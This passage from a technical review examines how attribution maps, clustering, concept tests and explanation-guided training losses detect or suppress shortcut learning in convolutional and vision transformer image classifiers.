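Concept activation was the only explanation method that led people to reject the spurious model, and only when they had a hint about what to look for. Their median rating was then 2. With the same hint, the median rating for SmoothGrad stayed at 3, the neutral middle of the scale.

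The maps did help somewhat, however. Without a hint, people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the spurious model 3 and the normal model 4, while people without explanations rated both 4. The maps seem to have made people more doubtful of the spurious model, though not enough to reject it. Influential training images lowered the normal model's rating as much as the spurious model's, so they made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

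Although concept activation succeeded, it does not solve the problem of unknown shortcuts either, because it only tests a concept that someone has already chosen. A person who thinks of testing the hospital tag could also paste it onto a few clean images and see whether the model's answers change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues calculated the spurious score.

These results look much worse for maps than those of the wolf experiments, but the tasks differed. Snow is easy to see and name, and participants in the wolf experiments saw errors that revealed the shortcut. In the first wolf experiment, all the participants were also trained in machine learning, and the researchers asked them directly how the classifier told the animals apart. A recommendation on a five-point scale is a less sensitive test, because someone can notice a shortcut and still think the model is good enough to use.

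### Replacing the person with a classifier

A map may contain evidence of a shortcut even if people cannot see it. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply to the 2022 study, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested this by training a classifier to tell whether a map came from a spurious or a normal model.

They used two datasets of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and planted one of three signals in the images: a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on the test maps, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

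The name comes from information theory. For an ideal classifier, the average loss in bits would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS},$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two collections of maps are. It is 0 if spurious and normal models produce the same maps equally often, and 1 if no map could come from both. Real classifiers were not close enough to the ideal for this formula, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

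With integrated gradients, the scores on dSprites were 0.80 for the square, 0.83 for the stripe and 0.72 for the noise. On 3dshapes they were between 0.99 and 1.00, and the classifier was almost as accurate on clean images from classes that never had the signal in training, even though the researchers could see no sign of the shortcut in the maps for those images.

They also show a weakness in the SSIM comparisons. When they replaced real maps with ideal ones and with pure noise in a toy example, the ideal maps scored 1.000 on the known-signal measure, but the noise scored 0.965. The explainer divergence score separated them clearly, at 0.82 against 0.51. The 2022 study had reported an SSIM close to zero for pairs of random images, so the result probably depends on how one scales the maps. Either way, a high similarity to the true answer means little unless one knows what an uninformative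 map would score.

The reply supports a narrower claim than the one in its subtitle, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. The classifier learned from the maps of 140 models, with labels showing which of them relied on the shortcut, so anyone who has those labels already knows what the shortcut is. The classifier may also have detected other effects of training on altered images, which don't necessarily show that a model relies on the shortcut. To help find an unknown shortcut, it would have to work on signals that were absent from its training examples.

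### Maps of vision transformers

The user studies described here all tested convolutional networks, except the first wolf experiment, which tested a classifier built on a convolutional network's features, so the results may not carry over to vision transformers. Nishankar and colleagues found in their benchmark that rankings of attribution methods on convolutional networks do not reliably transfer to transformers. Grad-CAM, which helped people most in the wolf task, was among the methods that became less stable on transformers with global attention, such as ViT-B.

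Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, ran a planted-background test on a small vision transformer, without human participants. They placed shapes or dinosaur pictures on textured backgrounds. In the balanced dataset, every object appeared equally often on every background. In the imbalanced one, the background helped predict the label. The table gives the share of attribution inside the object's outline for three gradient-based methods: DeepLIFT, input × gradient and integrated gradients.

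| Model | Balanced training images | Imbalanced training images |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 94% to 96% | 50% to 53% |
| Vision transformer | 68% to 71% | 49% to 58% |

The background shortcut lowered the share of attribution inside the object by more than 40 points for the convolutional network but by only 13 to 18 points for the transformer, because much of the transformer's attribution fell outside the object even without a shortcut. A person looking at a single transformer map would find it hard to tell a share of 70% from one of 57%.

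Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer's maps are more diffuse because attention can draw on any patch from the start. The smaller difference could also mean that the transformer relied less on the background, and the shares alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The test did not include rollout, GAE or AttnLRP.

*FunnyBirds* (2023) is a controlled test that does include methods designed for transformers. It uses computer-generated birds made of interchangeable parts, so removing a beak or a wing shows how much the model relies on it. The training images include birds with missing parts, which limits the missingness problem. On ViT-B, the LRP-based predecessor of GAE got the second-highest overall score of all the methods in the comparison. This is encouraging, but the test images contain no planted shortcut, so the result doesn't show whether the method would reveal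 one. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) warns that when a map decodes each patch token separately, nothing guarantees that the decoded content is meaningful, so using such maps to audit a model can mislead.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for a naturally occurring shortcut in chest X-rays, which often have text printed in a corner. In a ViT-B pretrained on ordinary photographs, they found one attention head that put 35% of its attention on a single patch of this text. On 62% of 200 X-rays, this head gave the top left corner more than twice as much attention per patch as the centre of the image. When they covered the corner with realistic-looking tissue, attention to the lungs rose by about half on those X-rays and stayed the same on the others.

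So the head does respond to the text. But a model trained only on ordinary photographs cannot have learned a link between hospital text and disease, and this head may just respond to high-contrast lettering. Full fine-tuning on X-rays left the share of affected images almost unchanged, at 62.5%. Fine-tuning may only have preserved the head's existing response to text, although Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that it reinforces a useful shortcut.

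They then switched off the head in a classifier that had been fine-tuned to diagnose chest X-rays. This changed 5% of the predictions, and predictions changed no more often on X-rays where the head attended to the corner (4.9%) than on the rest (5.2%). Switching off two more heads as well changed 10% of the predictions, again with no significant difference between the two groups. A second classifier gave a similar result.

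Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that the model stores information about the text in many places, so tests of the output don't detect it. A simpler explanation is that the diagnoses don't depend on the text. Painting over the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test. A person who saw only the bright corner in the attention map would probably have reported a shortcut like the hospital token in the pneumonia study, and that report may well have been wrong.

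## Do methods that compare many images find shortcuts better?

A shortcut is a pattern in a dataset, and a single image may show too little of the pattern to reveal it. Suppose the map of a horse photograph is bright in the lower left corner. That could be noise, or a response to something odd in this picture. If the same corner is bright in a fifth of all horse maps and in hardly any others, the classifier has probably learned a rule about it. The shortcut may also be missing from the image, like the planted patch in the sheep example, and then no map of that image can mark it.

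Averaging maps can also reveal effects too faint to see in a single map. Suppose a model's reliance on grass raises the score of the bottom row of patches by 0.2, while the scores vary from map to map with a standard deviation of 1. In the average of 400 maps, the standard deviation falls to 1/√400 = 0.05, a quarter of the increase. Averaging does not reduce errors that a method makes in every map, such as scoring edges or the middle of the image too highly.

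### Clustering the maps

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) sort the maps automatically, so that a person only has to look at a few groups. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size and shape.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering.
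4. Estimate how many distinct groups there are and show them to a person.

Spectral clustering treats the maps as a network with stronger links between more similar maps. In its simplest form, it uses the matrix $L = D - W$, where $W_{ij}$ is the similarity of maps $i$ and $j$, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each map's total similarity to the others. If the maps form $k$ groups with links inside each group and none between them, exactly $k$ eigenvalues of $L$ are zero. For example, if two maps are bright on the horse and two are bright in the corner, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups. Real groups overlap, so some of the $k$ smallest eigenvalues are only close to zero, but the number of eigenvalues before a large gap still suggests the number of groups.

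Lapuschkin and colleagues tried this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. Their horse classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older technique that summarises local edge patterns and passes the summary to a linear classifier. Its average precision on horses was 80.5%, against 81.6% for a convolutional network, so nobody could tell from the test scores that the two models worked differently.

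The Fisher vector model's maps fell into four clusters. One marked the horse and rider, and another marked hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The other two marked a copyright tag, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag near the bottom. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a photograph, the model no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a sports car in a meadow, the model classified the image as a horse. Removing the tag made no difference to the convolutional network.

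The horses are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same researchers had already found the tag in 2016 by looking at single maps. The aeroplanes are better evidence, because the clusters revealed a shortcut that nobody had suspected and that manual inspection of maps for all 20 classes had missed. The convolutional network needed square inputs, so the researchers had filled out each image by repeating its border pixels. Around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the shortcut.

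The clusters reflect where relevance lies, not the rule the model follows. The tag produced two clusters only because its position differed between portrait and landscape images. Grass that appears in a different place in each photograph might not form a cluster. And if every horse photograph had the tag in the same corner, all the maps would look alike and there would be no gap between eigenvalues to notice.

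Averaging the relevance maps could still help in that last case. The Fisher vector model's average horse map was bright at the bottom left, and its average boat map was bright along the bottom, where the water usually is. Some boats received negative relevance because they covered water.

The paper describes the method as summarising the model's strategies "without any human interaction", but a person still has to interpret each cluster. The work also predates vision transformers, though clustering needs only a collection of maps, so it could use those from GAE or AttnLRP. Any errors in those maps would carry over to the clusters. For example, a cluster of maps that highlight the sky might reflect background tokens that store information about the object, as in DINOv2, rather than a shortcut.

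### Comparing three models

OSCAR checks for a shortcut that someone already suspects, for instance that a diagnostic model relies on the patient's sex. To do this, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compares the maps of three models. The test model is the one under suspicion. The attribute model predicts the patient's sex from the same images. The balanced model does the same task as the test model, but its training data have little or no link between sex and diagnosis.

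For each test image, OSCAR divides the map into regions and ranks them by their average attribution. The median rank of each region over all the images gives a profile of where the model's attribution tends to lie. If the test model relies on the patient's sex, its profile should resemble the attribute model's. But the two could also be similar for an innocent reason, such as a tendency of all maps to favour the middle of the image. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes whatever the balanced model's profile can explain:

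$$\rho_{TA\cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TA} - \rho_{TB}\,\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{AB}^2)}}.$$

Here $T$, $A$ and $B$ stand for the test, attribute and balanced models, and each $\rho$ on the right is an ordinary correlation between two profiles. Suppose the test and attribute profiles each correlate at 0.5 with the balanced one. If they correlate at 0.8 with each other, the partial correlation is (0.8 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.73. If they correlate at 0.25, the partial correlation is zero.

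In one experiment, models had to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of faces. The test model's 10,000 training images included only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond, so it could get 99.5% of them right from the person's sex alone. A second experiment used chest X-rays with the same imbalance built in, and models had to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

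With Grad-CAM maps of a ResNet-50, the partial correlation was 0.96 to 0.97 for faces and 0.90 to 0.92 for X-rays. Achara and colleagues then added counterexamples until they made up 40% of the training data. The correlation fell below zero for faces and towards zero for X-rays, while worst-group accuracy rose.

Achara and colleagues repeated the analysis on a vision transformer with AttnLRP and report similar patterns. The correlations changed with the number of counterexamples much as they had for the other models, and were stable over 100 training runs. For faces, the regions that contributed most resembled those for ResNet-50, where the lower part of the face stood out when the shortcut was strong. On the X-rays, the chest stood out as the region related to the diagnosis. This is one of the few tests of AttnLRP on models with a known shortcut, and the result is encouraging. But they give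 the transformer results only as graphs and pictures, and did not compare AttnLRP with rollout or GAE.

OSCAR also separates information a model contains from information it uses. A simple classifier could read a person's sex from the internal features of the balanced face model almost as well as from those of the biased one (0.972 versus 0.982, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Yet the balanced model had much higher worst-group accuracy and a much lower partial correlation.

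To test whether the suspicious regions mattered, Achara and colleagues reweighted the convolutional networks' internal features to reduce or reverse those regions' influence. The ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on faces rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, but averaged 21.1% when they moved the same weights to other places in the image. On X-rays, the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and InceptionV3, another convolutional network, got slightly worse, possibly because signs of a patient's sex are spread over much of a chest X-ray and overlap with the regions that matter for the diagnosis.

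The significance tests deserve less confidence than the correlations because they shuffle the regions at random, as if each were independent. Grad-CAM gives only 7 × 7 = 49 values for a ResNet-50, and Achara and colleagues stretched these over the whole image before dividing it into smaller regions. Neighbouring regions therefore have similar values, so the p-values are probably too small.

The method also requires labels for the attribute and images that line up, so that a given region means roughly the same thing in each. Someone who has those labels can already detect the problem by measuring worst-group accuracy, but OSCAR also indicates where the shortcut lies. This is useful in medical images, where a model may recognise a patient's sex from signs that doctors cannot see. OSCAR can locate unexpected cues like these, but only for an attribute that someone already suspects.

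### Tracing an error to the training images

Training feature attribution looks for the shortcut in the training images. In the sheep example from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, the planted patch was a red square in the bottom right corner. The Grad-CAM map of the misclassified sheep mainly highlighted the animal. The map could still be correct, since parts of the animal may well have supported the prediction "cow".

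The method first looks for training images that influence how the model handles the test image:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{train}}),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}})\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the error that training reduces, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. Each gradient is the direction of parameter change that increases the loss on one image. If $S$ is close to 1, a training step that reduces the loss on one image also reduces it on the other, and if $S$ is close to −1, the step increases the loss on the other. The method then takes the gradient of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels to find the ones that affect the score most. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the patch, and their maps marked the patch.

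A separate experiment on CIFAR-10 tested whether the marked pixels affect learning. It kept only some of the pixels in a training image, took one further training step on that image and measured the change in loss on the test image. With the top 20% of the pixels, the test loss fell by 0.078 on average, whereas with a random 20% it rose by 0.083. The advantage shrank as more pixels remained and was no longer statistically significant at 70%.

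The paper also varied the strength of a shortcut by planting a patch on between 0% and 100% of the dog images in a small training set of dogs, ships and cars. It then put the same patch on test images of ships. The more training dogs had the patch, the more often the model classified these ships as dogs. More of the brightest pixels in the maps of the most harmful training images also fell inside the patch. However, the test ships contained the patch too, so an ordinary attribution map could have marked it. The sheep example is the main evidence for the harder case, where the shortcut is absent from the test image.

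Nobody has to name the shortcut beforehand, but someone needs a reason to trace a particular prediction. If all the test sheep had the patch as well, the model would classify them correctly and nobody would have a reason to investigate. The method can also trace correct predictions, but someone would then have to notice the patch among many unremarkable maps. For vision transformers, the paper compares only the appearance of the maps. The maps of a ViT-B had a blocky structure that followed its 16-pixel input patches, and no shortcut was planted in that model.

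### Hiding named concepts

Another approach is to test a long list of possible features, one after another. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, do this by intervention instead of using relevance maps. For each concept, such as "eyeglasses", they use SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, to find 50 images that fit the concept. SigLIP also picks out the patches where the concept appears, usually about 7% of the image. The method hides those patches with a filling such as blur, black or noise, and records the change in the classifier's output. The concept's overall score is

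$$\text{Attr}(c) = \frac{1}{s_c}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[M(x_i) - M(\tilde{x}_i)\big],$$

where $M(x_i)$ is the probability of the class for image $x_i$, $\tilde{x}_i$ is the same image with the concept hidden, $K$ is the number of images and $s_c$ is the standard deviation of the differences.

Dividing by $s_c$ gives low scores to concepts with erratic effects, but a high score doesn't necessarily indicate strong reliance. For example, if hiding one concept lowers the probability by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, its score is 2. If hiding another lowers it by 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.3, its score is only 1.

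Tokas and colleagues compared the scores with the effect of blacking out each concept along its outline. On a ViT-B, the rank correlation was 0.51 for faces and 0.34 for everyday scenes, against 0.21 and 0.09 for concept activation. This comparison favours their method, because both the method and the reference measure the change when regions are hidden. They address this objection with a shortcut test.

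They planted a coloured block in the training images, with a different colour for each class, and trained a separate classifier at each of eleven rates from 0% to 100%. At higher rates, a classifier can rely more on the block and less on real concepts, so its average attribution to real concepts should fall along with its accuracy on clean images. The correlation between attribution and accuracy was 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for everyday scenes. The correlation between concept activation and accuracy was 0.27 for faces and −0.42 for everyday scenes, neither statistically significant.

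The paper is inconsistent about what these figures measure. The text describes a correlation with accuracy on clean images, but the results table's caption refers to the gap between accuracy on clean images and on images with the block. Both quantities should fall as the classifier relies more on the block, so the direction of the result makes sense either way.

The test is also weaker evidence that the method finds shortcuts than the high correlations suggest. The method found only that the listed concepts mattered less. It did not identify the coloured block, which was not on the list. Someone with a single classifier would not have the ten others to compare it with, and could not tell from a low average whether the model relied on a shortcut or on legitimate features missing from the list.

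A long list can still turn up something surprising. Tokas and colleagues used a list of 79 object names to test which objects made ten image-captioning models use more male or female words. Ties were among the 20 objects most strongly linked to male words in nine of the models, and toasters, which few people would have thought to check, were among them in eight. But the list must include the right concept, and the concept must occupy a specific part of the image, so the method could not test lighting or a tint over the whole picture.

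### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspected

| Method | What it needs in advance | Can it find an unsuspected shortcut? | Evidence on vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral relevance analysis | Maps of many images | Yes, if it gives some maps a distinct pattern | None |
| OSCAR | A named attribute with labels, a balanced model and aligned images | Only an unsuspected cue to the named attribute | Faces and chest X-rays, with AttnLRP |
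| Training feature attribution | The training images and a prediction to trace, usually an error | Yes, if it leads to an error that someone notices | Visual comparison of maps |
| Hide and Seek | A list of concepts that can be hidden | Only if it is on the list | Agreement with masking along outlines |

Spectral relevance analysis has the best record because it revealed the aeroplane padding, a real flaw that its users had neither planted nor noticed. However, this is only one case, and it involved a convolutional network. The transformer tests show that OSCAR can work with AttnLRP when the attribute is known, but none of them involved looking for an unknown shortcut in a classifier.

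One image per class can sometimes be enough to find a shortcut. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* examined one image from each of seven ImageNet classes with known spurious features. It traced the class score back through the features its sparse autoencoders found. For a freight car, the features included a container, a wheel and graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet.

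The researchers then switched off the spurious feature for each class and measured how well the model could distinguish images of the real object from images with only the spurious feature. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the average score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell by 0.1 points. SpuFix, a method that analyses all the training images of a class, reached 0.917.

A single image therefore gave most of the benefit, partly because the method identifies what a feature is as well as where it appears. But the researchers had chosen images with an already documented shortcut. They had also interpreted the autoencoder features by looking at the images and patches that activated each one most strongly, so even this method relied on a collection of images to identify the graffiti.

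## How can an attribution map be built into training?

One way to discourage a model from using a shortcut is to change the training data, for instance by adding photographs of cows on beaches. Another is explanation-guided training, which keeps the same images but penalises the model when its attribution map highlights regions that a person has marked as irrelevant.

### The general loss

Ordinary training minimises a task loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, give a general form for methods that add a penalty on the map. Apart from a term that keeps the parameters small, it is

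$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_n \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n), y_n\big) + \lambda \sum_n \big\lVert m_n \odot E_\theta(x_n)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x_n$ is an image, $y_n$ is its label and $E_\theta(x_n)$ is its attribution map. The mask $m_n$ is 1 where the image is irrelevant and 0 on the object, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. If the object's attribution is 0.5 and two background patches have attributions of 0.3 and 0.1, the penalty before weighting is $0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.10$. The object adds nothing because its mask value is 0. The masks can come from people or from a segmentation model. They are used only in training, so the finished classifier is as fast as an ordinary one.

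Training adjusts each parameter according to how a small change in it affects the loss, so the map has to be differentiable with respect to the parameters. If the map only recorded whether each score passed a threshold, a small change in a parameter would almost never alter the map, so a penalty based on it would provide no gradient for training.

Many attribution maps are themselves made of gradients, and the penalty then involves second derivatives. For a single pixel $x$ and a single parameter $\theta$,

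$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^2 = 2\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}.$$

The last factor is the rate at which the model's sensitivity to the pixel changes with the parameter. In the simplest model, $f = \theta x$, the sensitivity is $\theta$, the penalty is $\theta^2$ and its derivative is $2\theta$, so training shrinks $\theta$ towards zero. In a deep network, the software has to differentiate through the backward pass that produced the map, which takes extra time and memory. GAE also requires this because it contains gradients with respect to the attention weights. Raw attention comes from the forward pass, so it needs only first derivatives.

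### Penalising gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced this kind of training for neural networks. Their loss is

$$\sum_n\left[-\log p_{n,y_n} + \lambda_1\sum_d\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_{nk}\Big)^2\right] + \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 ,$$

where $p_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for image $n$, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ is irrelevant. They considered rewarding large gradients on the object, but nobody knows in advance how large those should be, and a good model may have small ones for images it classifies with confidence. They therefore only shrink the gradients on irrelevant pixels.

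The sum of log-probabilities looks odd, but a model with two classes shows what it does. Let $p$ be the probability of one class and $z$ its logit minus the other's. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial x} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}.$$

For a confident prediction with $p = 0.99$, the logit's gradient is multiplied by −0.98 for the summed logarithms but only by about 0.01 for the probability itself. A penalty on the probability's gradient would therefore almost disappear on the images the model is surest about. Consistent with this, Ross (2018) remarks in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that gradients of probabilities are sharpest near the boundary between classes, while gradients of log-probabilities are more consistent elsewhere. The gradient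 of the summed logarithms is zero at $p = 0.5$, however strongly the pixel affects the logits, but this should matter little once training has moved most predictions away from 0.5.

$\lambda_1$ is usually chosen by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out images. If those images also contain the shortcut, this favours a model that uses it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the task loss are about the same size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten did little harm, but with a much larger $\lambda_1$ the model did no better than guessing.

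Their main image test was Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but 55% on the test images. With the penalty on the squares, test accuracy rose to about the 96% that the same network reached on ordinary digits.

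They also proposed a version for when nobody knows the shortcut. It trains a model, marks the pixels where the model's gradients are largest as irrelevant, and trains another model that has to learn a different rule. A person then chooses among the models. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition restored normal accuracy, but after further repetitions the models sometimes began to use the squares again.

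Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, apply the idea to medical scans, with an outline of the lesion as the mask. They penalise the gradient of the score for "unhealthy", $\hat y_1$, outside the lesion:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_x \mathcal{L}_c + \left\lVert \frac{\partial \hat y_1}{\partial x}\,(1 - x_{\text{seg}})\right\rVert_2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the task loss and $x_{\text{seg}}$ is 1 inside the lesion. A "contrast" version replaces $\hat y_1$ with the size of the difference between the scores for "unhealthy" and "healthy". Unlike the basic penalty, it ignores a background change that raises both scores equally and so leaves the diagnosis the same. If the scores are logits, the contrast penalty acts on $\partial z/\partial x$, as in *Right for the Right Reasons* but without the factor $1-2p$.

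Simpson and colleagues tested the contrast version on four datasets with 64 or 128 training images each, and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The AUC rose from 0.809 to 0.836 for livers, from 0.776 to 0.783 for pancreatic tumours and from 0.864 to 0.877 for hearts, but fell from 0.826 to 0.798 for brain tumours, a loss about as large as the biggest gain. The scans had no planted shortcut, so the results concern overfitting on small samples more than shortcuts.

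### Penalising propagated relevance

Input gradients are hard to train on in deep networks because they become noisy. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli, 2024) penalises LRP maps instead and calls the resulting classifier ISNet. Its loss is $(1-P)L_C + P L_{LRP}$, where $L_C$ is the task loss, $L_{LRP}$ is the penalty on the LRP maps, and $P$ is the penalty's weight, between 0 and 1.

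The penalty uses the absolute value of every score, so background evidence against a class is penalised as much as evidence for it. Dividing the map by the average score on the object prevents the model from lowering the penalty by shrinking the whole map. The background scores are then combined into one number $r$, a mixture of their average and maximum; including the maximum means that a small bright spot still counts. With the method's usual setting, the penalty for a map simplifies to $\ln(1+r)$. A further term keeps the total relevance on the object within a normal range.

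The penalty covers the maps for every class, not just the correct one. For example, if two classes both have a logit of 2 and a hospital tag lowers the second class's logit to −3, the probability of the first class rises from 0.5 to 0.993. The tag's effect shows up only in the second class's map, because the tag didn't change the first class's logit.

Computing one map per class makes training slow when there are many classes, and ImageNet would need 1,000 maps per image. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) reduces the number to one or two. One variant starts LRP from $\ln\big(P_c/(1-P_c)\big)$, where $P_c$ is the probability of the class with the lowest logit. This quantity depends on every logit, so a single map can show a tag that affects only the other classes.

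The original ISNet tests included photographs of three dog breeds with a geometric shape added to the background. In training, the shape indicated the breed. For the misleading test, the researchers paired the shapes with different breeds. They also trained models to detect COVID-19 and tuberculosis from chest X-rays, with each disease's images coming from different hospitals, and tested them on X-rays from new sources. The scores are macro-average F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

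| Model | Dogs, shape as in training | Dogs, misleading shape | COVID-19, new sources | Tuberculosis, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, no penalty | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.546 | 0.566 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 0.851 | 0.299 | 0.550 | 0.663 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 0.935 | 0.100 | 0.466 | 0.599 |
| Penalty on LRP | 0.548 | 0.548 | 0.773 | 0.738 |
| Segment the object, then classify it | 0.519 | 0.518 | 0.645 | 0.576 |
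| Vision transformer, no penalty | 0.637 | 0.399 | 0.460 | 0.526 |

With the LRP penalty, changing the shape did not affect the score on dogs. A network trained without any shapes scored 0.556 on plain photographs, so removing the shortcut lowered the score by almost nothing. On tuberculosis X-rays from the training sources, the LRP-trained network scored 0.974, slightly below most of the other networks. It led only on X-rays from new sources, as one would expect if the others relied on something specific to the training sources.

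The choice of map seems to matter most in deep networks. With a 19-layer network on the dog images, a penalty on input × gradient did about as well as LRP. With a 121-layer network on X-rays with planted shapes, the input × gradient penalty scored 0.417 when the shape was misleading, compared with 0.775 for LRP.

The vision transformer in these tests was trained without a penalty, so its low scores don't show whether one would have helped. Elisha and colleagues have since fine-tuned vision transformers by optimising their AttnLRP maps.

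### Penalising attention

A vision transformer also allows a more direct penalty, on the attention weights. Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki (2025), in *Learning Object Focused Attention*, train each patch on an object to attend only to patches of the same kind of object. They build a table $B$ with a 1 wherever two patches share an object region and a 0 elsewhere, turn its rows into target weights, and add the distance from the model's attention table to the loss:

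$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\lVert S'' - B''\rVert_2 .$$

$S''$ is the matrix of attention weights and $B''$ the matrix of targets, both with the rows of background patches set to zero. The value of $\alpha$ is 0.7 in most experiments. In ViT-B, the penalty applies to layers 1, 7 and 12, with slightly more weight on later layers.

The paper describes the target for an object with $k$ patches as $1/k$ for each of those patches and zero for the rest. But it computes this target by applying a softmax to ones and zeros, which would make it much less concentrated on the object. For an object that covers 49 of 196 patches, an ordinary softmax would put only 48% of the weight on the object. Unless the code treats zeros specially, the penalty therefore encourages a moderate shift towards the object rather than full concentration on it.

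To test the models, Trivedy and colleagues used an image generator to replace the backgrounds of 5,000 COCO photographs with an ocean, desert, forest, meadow or beach. The models had to list all the objects in each picture. The table shows how many points of mean average precision, a standard score for this task, the models lost on the new backgrounds.

| Model | Pretraining data | Loss without penalty | Loss with penalty |
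|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 9.3 | 2.2 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k | 6.9 | 3.0 |

Both versions of each model were tested on the same edited images, so damage from the editing alone is unlikely to explain the difference. This is good evidence that the penalty made the models less sensitive to backgrounds, at least for objects like those that had masks in training.

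The penalty takes little compute, but it uses raw attention, so it does not account for the class or the value vectors. As written, it also covers only patch tokens, so it would not stop a CLS token from attending directly to the grass.

### A penalty satisfied in vain

A model can bring a gradient penalty down to zero and still depend entirely on the shortcut. Suppose a shortcut has the value $s = 1$ in every training image of one class and $s = -1$ in every image of the other. The model's score is the logit of the first class minus that of the second:

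$$z(s) = \begin{cases} -5 & s < -0.5 \\ 10s & -0.5 \le s \le 0.5 \\ 5 & s > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

At $s = 1$ and $s = -1$ the score is flat, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero at every training point. The task loss is also close to zero, because the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.993 at both points. Training therefore barely changes the model, even though flipping $s$ from 1 to −1 moves the probability of the first class from 0.993 to 0.007.

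Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help, since the product is also zero. LRP can fail in the same way. For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute this score as $z = \max(0, 10s+5) - \max(0, 10s-5) - 5$. At $s = 1$, the basic LRP rule assigns the shortcut a relevance of 10 through one unit and −10 through the other, so the total is zero. Integrated gradients starting from $s = 0$ would assign the shortcut the full score of 5, because the path includes values of $s$ where the score is still rising.

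Heo and colleagues found a similar effect in a small network with two inputs, one of them a shortcut. With the gradient penalty, the boundary between the classes did not depend on the shortcut near any training point, but it curved between those points, so the shortcut still affected other predictions. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that makes the whole function smoother, straightened the boundary. They also proved, for a simple family of regression models, that a model with zero gradients at the training points can still depend on the shortcut, and that this dependence shrinks only as the function gets smoother. But smoothing the whole function can make it harder for the model to learn from the object.

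Their alternative is to change the irrelevant region during training and penalise the resulting errors:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa} \ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),y\big).$$

The change $\epsilon$ applies only where the mask $m$ is 1, and no pixel may change by more than $\kappa$. In the flat example with $\kappa = 2$, changing $s$ from 1 to −1 raises the loss from 0.007 to about 5, so the model can no longer satisfy the penalty while still relying on $s$.

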